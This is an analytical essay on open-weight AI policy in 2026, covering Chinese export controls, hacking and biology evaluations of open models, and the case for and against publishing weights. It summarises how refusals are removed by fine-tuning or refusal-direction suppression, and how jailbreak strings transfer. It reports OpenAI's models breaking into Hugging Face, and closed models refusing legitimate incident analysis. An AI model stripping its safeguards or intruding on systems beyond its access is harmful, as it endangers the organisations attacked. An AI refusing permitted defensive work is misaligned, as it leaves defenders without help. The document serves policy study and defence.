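Beijing has far more direct control over new releases, because Chinese companies produce most of the largest open-weight models. In July Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to Cheung and Wang's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. They add that officials raised the idea of treating leaks and theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

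Chinese scholars had already proposed sorting models into tiers. Chen Bing of Nankai University presented one scheme in May at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic models would only have to file information with a regulator. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and models that are relevant to national security would normally stay closed.

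Another scholar, Huang Li, favours a negative list that would prohibit publishing any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the part about computer flaws would cover almost every good coding model, since programmers also have to find flaws to fix their own software.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) summarises an explanation of the draft from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV.

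| Technology or activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Models trained on China's "core data" | Export ban |
| Models trained on "important data", whatever their size | Restricted |
| Agents above a set level of performance | Restricted |
| Agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Export ban |
| AI chip design and fast links for large computing clusters | On the list |
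| Access through an API, app or web page | Not covered |

The draft also sets thresholds for large models: training compute above 10^26 FLOP, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. The account's wording suggests meeting any one of these is enough. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

The parameter threshold can catch models that American and European laws treat lightly. Suppose a model has 2.1 trillion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token, and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens:

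C ≈ 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than half the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a twentieth of California's threshold for a frontier model, but the model would still be on China's list. The top-ten criterion matters even more for open-weight supply, because it applies to exactly the models that could compete with the best closed ones.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. K3's published weights should therefore be exempt, but the exemption does not cover a model whose weights have not been released. Its developer would still need permission, though perhaps with less paperwork.

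Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). Yuyuan Tantian said on 22 October, six days after the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters. If the account is accurate, Chinese officials regard posting weights online as requiring clearance, whereas American export law exempts it.

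### Whether Beijing is closing the door

Some observers think the draft will eventually lead to the end of Chinese open weights. "A Closing Door on Open Weights?", a CNAS analysis published in October, describes the controls as a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models. The July meetings and the draft's choice of targets support this view. The draft also gives companies a new reason to keep their best models closed, since they can sell access abroad through an API without falling under the controls. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max only as a service on 16 November, the day after public comments closed, although its wish for cloud revenue is enough to explain that decision.

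The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) offers another reading, that Beijing is showing it can shut off the supply but is not doing so. Beijing set a precedent in August 2020, when it added content-recommendation technology to the same export list while Washington was trying to force a sale of TikTok. TikTok kept running abroad, but its owner could not sell the algorithm without Beijing's approval. The quick clearance of DeepSeek and MiniMax and the simplified licensing for open-source exports also fit this reading.

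China still has strong reasons to allow releases. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Open weights let developers elsewhere improve Chinese models on their own machines, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a leading model without waiting for its developer. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that within a day of K3's release, Alibaba's cloud unit said its chips could run the model, and a computing platform based on Huawei chips had adapted to it. Releases also serve a commercial purpose. A director at Z.ai said American customers "just don't accept your API" if it comes from a Chinese company, so publishing the weights is the only way to reach them.

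Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, considers what might lead Chinese officials to restrict open-weight models. Webster doubts that dissidents' use of the models would, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. Cyberattacks on Chinese systems are a more plausible trigger, as is a demonstration that a model can help create a dangerous pathogen. Chinese experts told Webster that American labs would probably meet new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to stop Chinese releases. But if open-weight models are only four months behind, officials would have at most four months to notice a problem, agree on a response and halt a release.

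Events in the second half of 2026 suggest that Beijing is securing the power to stop releases but not yet using it. That is already a substantial change for anyone who depends on new Chinese models. Moonshot could decide for itself to publish K3 in July, but K3's successor will probably need approval from officials who have not explained how they will judge it. Their decision on whether to approve the full weights of a model that leads the world at something Beijing considers sensitive will be a better test than the clearances so far.

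### What a restriction could enforce

A restriction works best before publication, because the Chinese government knows who its leading developers are and can punish a company or its managers for an unauthorised release. The main risk is that a single employee with access to the files could leak them anonymously, which may explain officials' interest in the National Security Law. After publication, enforcement depends on where people get the model and where they run it.

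Washington could order Hugging Face, an American-owned model repository, to remove models from named Chinese developers. Most casual users would not look elsewhere, but others could turn to ModelScope in China or to file-sharing networks. Modified copies are a bigger problem, because uploaders can leave out the name of the parent model. Comparing weights can often expose a renamed copy, but it works poorly for a new model trained on the outputs of a Chinese model such as Qwen. The government would also have to decide when an adapted model no longer counts as Chinese. A strict rule would remove the many large American models adapted from Chinese ones.

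**Cloud hosts** are much easier to control, because so few companies can serve a model like K3. The liability order that the White House considered in 2025 would probably have worked as a ban, because no host can guarantee that trillions of parameters contain no backdoor. But customers could send their requests to a host in another country or to the Chinese developer itself, so a rule meant to keep American data away from Beijing could send more of it there. War on the Rocks warns that each additional compliance requirement may push developers towards less regulated alternatives, including services in China.

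The government can use procurement rules to set conditions for its suppliers and refuse to pay those that break them. The reach of these rules depends on their wording. The law against Huawei equipment bars agencies from contracting with companies that rely on it, even if they use it only outside federal work. The chairmen's proposal, as Smalley describes it, covers only federal contract work. A contractor could keep a Chinese model for its other customers, though many would find it simpler to run one system for everyone. Suppliers also have to know what they are using, and a contractor might buy a coding assistant from a company that fine-tuned a Chinese model and never said so. A bill of materials would help, but only if every company in the supply chain filled it in honestly.

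No government can recall private copies of a model's weights. K3's weights total 1.56 terabytes and take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection, after which the model can run offline. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* concludes that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. Regulated businesses would still obey a ban, but criminals and most hobbyists would not.

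An American ban on use would therefore end much lawful business but leave the files in circulation. It would affect new releases less directly, because developers such as Moonshot could no longer count on American hosting revenue.

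## The safety case against open release

The fact that nobody can recall published weights would matter little if the models were harmless. Critics of open release argue that the best ones no longer are, on five premises:

1. A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them.
2. It cannot see how people use the weights or cut off those who misuse them.
3. Users can remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model.
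4. Open-weight models are reaching levels of ability, above all in hacking and biology, at which misuse could do serious harm.
5. They reach those levels so soon after closed models that defenders have little time to prepare.

If all five are true, publishing a sufficiently capable model creates a lasting danger that nobody can manage, and its developer should keep the weights private. People disagree mostly about how dangerous today's models are and how much a release adds to what attackers already have. Few dispute what a developer loses by publishing.

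### What a developer gives up by publishing

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards. (They work for Concordia AI, an organisation concerned with AI safety, and for Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in the question.) If a developer wrongly holds a model back, it can publish the model a month later and its users lose only that month, whereas wrongly publishing is an error it cannot correct. This is a good reason to delay release when a few more weeks of testing could settle a doubt, but not to delay it indefinitely.

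A published model can become more dangerous over time, although the danger can also fade as attackers move to better models and defenders fix the flaws it can find. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), add-on software for using tools and working in steps raised the best models' success rate on a programming benchmark by almost 40% in late 2024. Further training can do more. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3, built on the same base, in August. According to Z.ai's own description of *GLM-5.3*, extra training alone more than doubled its scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. An outsider with enough money and skill could in principle have attempted something similar with the June weights, so a test on release day may greatly underestimate what people will eventually get a model to do.

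The developer also gives up the monitoring and account bans that closed developers rely on. Hosts can do some of this work. Their checks would cover most users of the very largest models, but not an attacker who rents chips and runs the files privately. Tse and colleagues sort possible users into four groups, from people who only run ready-made software to organisations with resources like the developer's, but warn against judging each group separately. A professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and upload the result for anyone to download.

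Closed models are not secure either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it tested, but for some kinds of malicious request, breaking one model took its experts 40 times as much effort as breaking another released six months earlier. The developer of a closed model can also fix a weakness for all its customers at once. Keeping weights private therefore makes a model safer, but how much safer depends on how well the company guards it.

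Nobody has found a way to make refusals last in a published model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave their own employer's model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, additional training until it refused almost no unsafe requests, while keeping its general ability intact. Safeguards can also weaken by accident when a business fine-tunes a model on ordinary data.

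Attackers may not even need to remove a model's safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested a leading open model with its safeguards in place. According to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) without saying why. Security professionals make the same request every day, so a model can't tell from the task alone whether it is helping an attacker.

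### How good open models are at hacking

The most useful public evidence on dangerous abilities concerns hacking, because testers can watch a model try to attack a computer they control. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones.

The narrower of AISI's two kinds of test had 70 tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. Eighteen were suitable for a technically minded beginner, 25 for an apprentice and 19 for a practitioner, and eight needed at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

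In the other test, the model had to carry out a long attack on a simulated company network by itself. The main network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and an attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the best closed models when it was released seven months before V4-Pro.

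AISI concluded that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, compared with a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the results from its test networks weaker evidence than those from its 70 tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. When a model stalls partway through an attack, the testers also can't tell whether it lacks a hacking skill or has lost track of a long job.

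The open models were much cheaper to run. At list prices, one full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt, although repetition doesn't help with a step the model can never complete. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro $0.28. AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so these prices aren't what it actually paid.

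AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the study probably underestimated them slightly. But the simulated networks were easier to attack than a well-run company's systems, because they had no staff watching for intruders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances AISI had recorded. AISI did not claim that open models would repeat those advances on the same schedule.

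Early testing suggested that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. CAISI (2026) and AISI tested it together in July, a few days before Moonshot published the weights. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models are scored on how far they get towards taking control of the program. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4% and the leading American models 76.2%. The American models reached the final stage, at which an attacker can run any code they like, on about 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 never reached it.

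K3 also fell well short of the best American models on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average compared with their 28.5. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. CAISI takes this as evidence that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

A 10% success rate is more worrying than it sounds if the attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, 22 of them give a 90% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are realistic when failure has no consequences, as when someone searches published code for flaws on their own computer. They are less realistic on a live network, where, as Wallace and colleagues note, repeated failures are likely to attract attention.

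The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 did worse at hacking than in general use. American officials accuse Moonshot of training K3 on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about it. If this is right, a closed developer's safeguards can restrict imitators as well as customers, though apparently only for a short time.

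Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from 8 December, reports that K3.1 Pro performed as well as Anthropic's restricted hacking model of June 2026 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. It also reports that each successful attack cost about $42 and that K3.1 Pro did not refuse any requests.

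Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The broad finding is more secure, since K3.1 Pro completed attacks that would have seemed unlikely given K3's July results. Neither model could break into AISI's hardest network, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have done so.

The table lists these results alongside one from Epoch AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that, in Epoch AI's data, GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

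| Tester and test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined hacking score | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, combined hacking score | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
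| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 5 months, to publication of the weights |

These estimates agree well given that the testers used different tasks, and they are close to the lag of about four months in general ability. K3's poor results in July are consistent with them. Closed models had improved sharply in the spring, so the gap in points was wide, but open models still caught up in about the usual time.

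### Whether five months is enough, and whether attackers care

The lag matters because it gives defenders time when only closed developers' customers have a certain ability. In that time, defenders have to get access to the closed model, find the flaws it can find, write the fixes and persuade people to install them. Five months is plenty for a web browser that updates itself overnight, but it may be useless for a hospital with old equipment that can't be taken out of service. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot, according to The Next Web. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to have the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

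There is much less evidence of harm from open-weight models outside the laboratory. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, a security practitioner's newsletter from September, Sanabria (2026) observes that criminals use AI for phishing messages and copied websites, but finds no visible rise in attacks using previously unknown flaws. Criminals still make enough money from old flaws that companies never fixed. This is a good reason to doubt that better flaw-finding will immediately lead to more crime. It is less reassuring for models that can carry out an entire attack, because Sanabria expects criminals to adopt them quickly if they work.

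At least one case points this way. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. However, an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the case doesn't establish that open weights made the attack possible. Özcan and colleagues reasonably warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe as proof of safety, but critics of open release can't treat it as proof of danger either.

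### How much a release adds

A model that helps attackers does little extra harm if they could already get the same help elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step test of marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could do with existing tools and closed models. Several of the paper's 25 co-authors worked for organisations that favour openness, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. The paper applies the test to the automated search for software flaws. The last column of the table shows the same test applied with the evidence from 2026.

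| Step | Answer in early 2024 | Answer in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws automatically | Models also build exploits and carry out whole attacks on simulated networks |
| Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have good flaw-finding tools, some of them free | They can also try to get around the safeguards of much stronger closed models |
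| Describe existing defences | Several layers of security, and rewards for people who report flaws | The same, plus a few months' use of better closed models |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers finding flaws with an open model | Strong test results, but few documented attacks |
| Judge how easily people can defend against it | Fairly easily, because defenders can use the same models on their own systems | Easily where fixes spread fast, otherwise not |
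| State the assumptions | Defenders keep the better tools, and the balance between attack and defence stays stable | Defenders keep them for about five months, and the balance is uncertain |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the marginal risk was low. They also found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had skipped or only partly completed steps needed to show that open models made matters worse. But they found that open image models had already caused clear harm through fake sexual images of real people, and they thought good defences would be hard to build.

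The 2024 answer on software flaws no longer holds without qualification. How far it has changed depends on what one assumes attackers would otherwise use. The Last Ones gives a rough illustration:

Added ability = steps the new model completes − steps the best available alternative completes

K3's 17 steps were six more than GLM-5.2's 11, but the best American models averaged 28.5, so K3 added nothing beyond them. However, CAISI and AISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. K3 therefore added about six steps for a criminal whom those safeguards would stop, but may have added none for an intelligence service with its own experts and tools.

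Closed developers' choices can change the marginal risk of releasing an open model. An open model of a given strength adds less risk if a closed model improves and attackers can easily trick it into helping them, but adds more if the closed developer then restricts access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. The better such controls work, the less a publisher of open weights can argue that attackers would have had the same help anyway.

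Comparing new models with earlier open ones has a different weakness, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose developers agree that a new model may go at most six steps beyond the best existing open one. If that model is at step 11, the next three releases could reach steps 17, 23 and 29. All three would comply, and the last would exceed the average of July's best closed models. Wallace and colleagues warned of this and recommended that developers also look at absolute risk. One remedy is to compare every release with what was available on a fixed date, and another is to cap the ability of open releases, whatever others have published.

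Kapoor and colleagues say their test doesn't decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh benefits against risks, and it covers only dangers someone has already thought of. Its main value is that it makes people name the alternative they have in mind. Tse and colleagues use it to decide how much testing a model needs. They would require the most demanding evaluation and an outside audit for a model that surpasses the best closed ones, and allow lighter checks for one well behind them.

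### What the biology trial shows

Biology is harder to test than hacking, because a model's correct answers don't show whether a person could use them to grow a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested what people could do in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use AI models or the internet alone for a set of tasks that together resemble producing a virus from genetic material. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, and the difference was not significant.

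This trial is the best evidence against the claim that a chatbot turns a beginner into a capable biologist. Lack of practical skill seems to have held people back more than lack of information did. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed a real effect. The result is statistically compatible with AI having nearly doubled the completion rate or having lowered it. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skill and might gain more from advice.

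The trial also didn't test open-weight models in particular. It is relevant to them because open models eventually reach the level of earlier closed ones. The result is reassuring about open models as strong as the AI of mid-2025, but today's open models are stronger. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 as equal in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and open models have improved since June. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with newer models to learn whether the result still holds.

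Written tasks give more cause for concern. AISI asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus and found that those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan. For illustration, if one in ten people succeeded with the internet alone, about one in three would succeed with AI. Both results can be true, because a beginner may still fail in the laboratory with a plan that an expert calls feasible. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though it did not check whether the answers were correct. The evidence of danger is noticeably weaker in biology than in hacking, but the possible harm is larger, so even a smaller probability deserves attention.

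### Testing the worst version before release

One of developers' three main replies to these concerns is to find out before release what a hostile user could turn the model into, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they removed the model's refusals and trained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking.

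The altered model improved considerably at biology, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm. On tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. The extra training made hardly any difference to its hacking ability. It could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and the researchers estimated that it would have needed 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them.

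OpenAI published the weights partly because of these results. The method is a large improvement on counting the unaltered model's refusals, from which a developer can learn almost nothing about a determined attacker. It still has weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues had limited training material and used simple supporting software, so a better-equipped attacker might have got further. They did not alter the competing open models in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. OpenAI also designed the test and judged the result itself, although it wanted to release the model.

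OpenAI found that more training added little to gpt-oss's hacking ability, and attributed this mainly to the model's general failings as an agent, such as poor use of time and giving up too soon. A year later, Z.ai more than doubled exploitation scores with GLM-5.3 by training a stronger base model further. A finding that extra training doesn't help one model may therefore not hold for the next, so developers have to repeat the test every time.

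Tse and colleagues want worst-case testing to be required before any leading open-weight release, and repeated whenever a developer materially changes a model's training or the tools it can use. Z.ai helped write that recommendation in November 2026. According to CAISI, it reported no results for hacking ability or safeguards when it released GLM-5.2 in June. Even if every developer ran these tests, they would only learn what they were about to release. Wallace and colleagues thought it possible that even small open models would reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace. Accurate test results might then be a reason not to release a model.

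### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more ambitious reply is to build a model that has little dangerous knowledge to recover. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to teach the dangerous material back, as an attacker would. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier protections had withstood. They were no worse at unrelated tasks.

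Filtering works better than refusals because there is less knowledge for an attacker to uncover. A refusal leaves the knowledge in the model and only makes the model less likely to use it. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences now available to publishers of open weights.

Filtering training data has a serious gap. O'Brien and colleagues themselves found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. This may matter more as people turn models into agents that read documents on their own. The experiment also used models far smaller than K3, and a larger model might work out more of what the filter removed. Tse and colleagues add that researchers do not yet know which training texts produce which abilities.

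Partial filtering of training data seems to achieve little. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and cut the amount of text in several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found no effect on biology scores. The reduction was much milder than the removal in *Deep Ignorance*, so the two results do not conflict, but they suggest that filtering has to be thorough to work.

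Filtering training data also suits biology much better than hacking. A coding assistant doesn't need information on how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but it needs information on software flaws to fix them, so filtering that out would damage the product. Filtering would not have prevented GLM-5.3's gains, which came after the base model was finished. Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise finding flaws.

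Newer experiments try to get around the problem by confining a dangerous ability to one part of a model, which the developer could then leave out of the published files. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have so far made this work only at small scale. If it worked in a large model, a company could sell the full version to customers it had checked and give away a version without the dangerous part. The company would also have to keep the public from restoring the missing ability through training, which most earlier safeguards failed to do.

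### Delaying the weights

The remaining reply is to release a model in stages, first to selected security companies, then to paying customers, and finally as open weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold the weights back for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios reports that on Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and trailed only those two at building exploits.

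Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly delayed releasing weights for safety reasons before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Greg Brockman, president of Z.ai's competitor OpenAI, responded by warning about open-weight models with near-leading hacking skills. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

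With a lag of about five months, eleven more days lengthens defenders' preparation time by only roughly 7%. The delay could still be useful if the partners used it to fix flaws that GLM-5.3 would have revealed to everyone. It could also give Z.ai a last chance to reconsider the release, but only if the company was willing to keep the weights private after a bad result. Any stronger refusals Z.ai added in that time would have lasted only until somebody removed them, and the company acknowledged that it would have no control over the model after release.

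Tse and colleagues suggest longer or stricter arrangements, such as giving vetted researchers access without publishing the weights, or allowing only approved users to download them. Approved downloads are risky because one leak makes the model public, as happened to Meta's first Llama within a week. Access on the developer's own servers is safer but gives researchers less freedom to examine and change the model. Under the framework, developers would suspend the release of models whose risks are unacceptable.

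A company that suspends a release loses users and influence, while the public gains little safety if a rival soon publishes an equally capable model. Three months after Z.ai's delay, anyone could download K3.1 Pro. Özcan and colleagues describe the same problem, in which one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another releases its equal with hardly any testing. They propose common standards that would tie a model's openness to evidence of its safety. To have much effect, such standards would have to bind Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, and China's government is best placed to impose them. The Next Web, citing Webster's research, reports that Chinese rules currently focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

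## The safety case for open release

Supporters of open release argue that published weights also prevent harm. Outside scientists can study the models properly, and defenders can run them on sensitive systems. Nobody can cut users off from a model they hold, and no small group of firms or states controls the technology. These benefits have to outweigh the marginal risk of an irreversible release. The case for publishing is also weaker if a developer could provide most of them by giving selected people supervised access.

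### Research that needs the weights

The research argument for open release rests on the assumptions that some safety questions can't be settled from a model's answers alone and that developers won't settle all of them. Michaelov and colleagues sort studies by what the scientist needs. A closed model is enough to show that something is possible or to produce a solution that people can check. Measuring a closed model's performance reliably is possible only in principle, because the model and its hidden filters may change between experiments. Tracing how a model arrives at an answer internally is impossible without the weights.

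Two well-known studies show what researchers can do with open weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues examined 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusal depended largely on one pattern of internal activity. When they suppressed the pattern, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used open models' internals to calculate which strings of characters would make them comply with harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and other closed systems, so open weights helped reveal a weakness in those systems too. Both studies also gave attackers a method for getting models to comply with harmful requests.

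Some work on open-weight models doesn't support the safety case for open release. *Deep Ignorance* used models trained for that paper, and OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it, so neither study needed anyone else's published weights.

Supervised access lets researchers answer some questions that they can't answer with open weights, because it can cover the newest closed models. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) arranged for two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior. One of those models was an internal prototype, which OpenAI has since encrypted and closed to its own researchers. Other scientists can read the assessment but can't repeat it. Michaelov and colleagues list what closed developers could offer instead, including the ability to choose an exact version, a promise to keep old versions available,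 and access to the bare model without filters. To their knowledge, no developer offers the first two with adequate assurances.

Supervised access could therefore replace much of what open weights provide, but for now it mostly doesn't. A bigger problem for the argument is that researchers need only some good open-weight models, which they already have. Arditi and colleagues made their discovery using models well behind the best of their day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. For stronger models, the research argument requires that an important behaviour appear only in them. Few universities could afford to rent the chips to study such a model. Tse and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can fully reproduce how a developer made a model without the data and training code.

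### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

The defensive argument is that security teams have to handle dangerous material, often on systems they can't open to another company, and that closed models either refuse the work or require sending the data away. The best evidence is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An intruder entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 logged events full of real attack commands. It first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which kept the stolen credentials in the logs from being sent elsewhere for analysis, and finished in hours a job that would usually take days.

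Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company also used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack. Hugging Face itself says an existing monitoring system detected the attack, but doesn't name the model in that system and mentions GLM-5.2 only for the later analysis. The company also says the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", although its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has since used the case to promote open models.

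The refusals were partly a deliberate choice. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models that refused as Claude Opus and Fable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set Fable 5's filters to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Two weeks before the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic added a stricter filter that it knew would block more legitimate work. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also refused another team's security requests.

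Closed developers can fix much of this by checking who their customers are. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for security work. But a company has to join such a programme before it is attacked, and it still has to send its data to the developer. In this case, Hugging Face could have ended up sending credentials to OpenAI, whose models had stolen them.

Open models also do well on more routine defensive work. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 50 tasks in which they had to read a report on an attack, search system logs for traces of it and write a rule to detect it. The table shows some of these models' scores and what each model cost to run on all the tasks.

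| Model | Developer's country | Weights published | Score (maximum 1) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | China | Yes | 0.74 | $2 |
| Kimi K3 | China | Yes | 0.72 | $32 |
| Grok 4.6 | United States | No | 0.71 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | No | 0.69 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | No | 0.68 | At least $9 |
| Inkling | United States | Yes | 0.57 | $9 |
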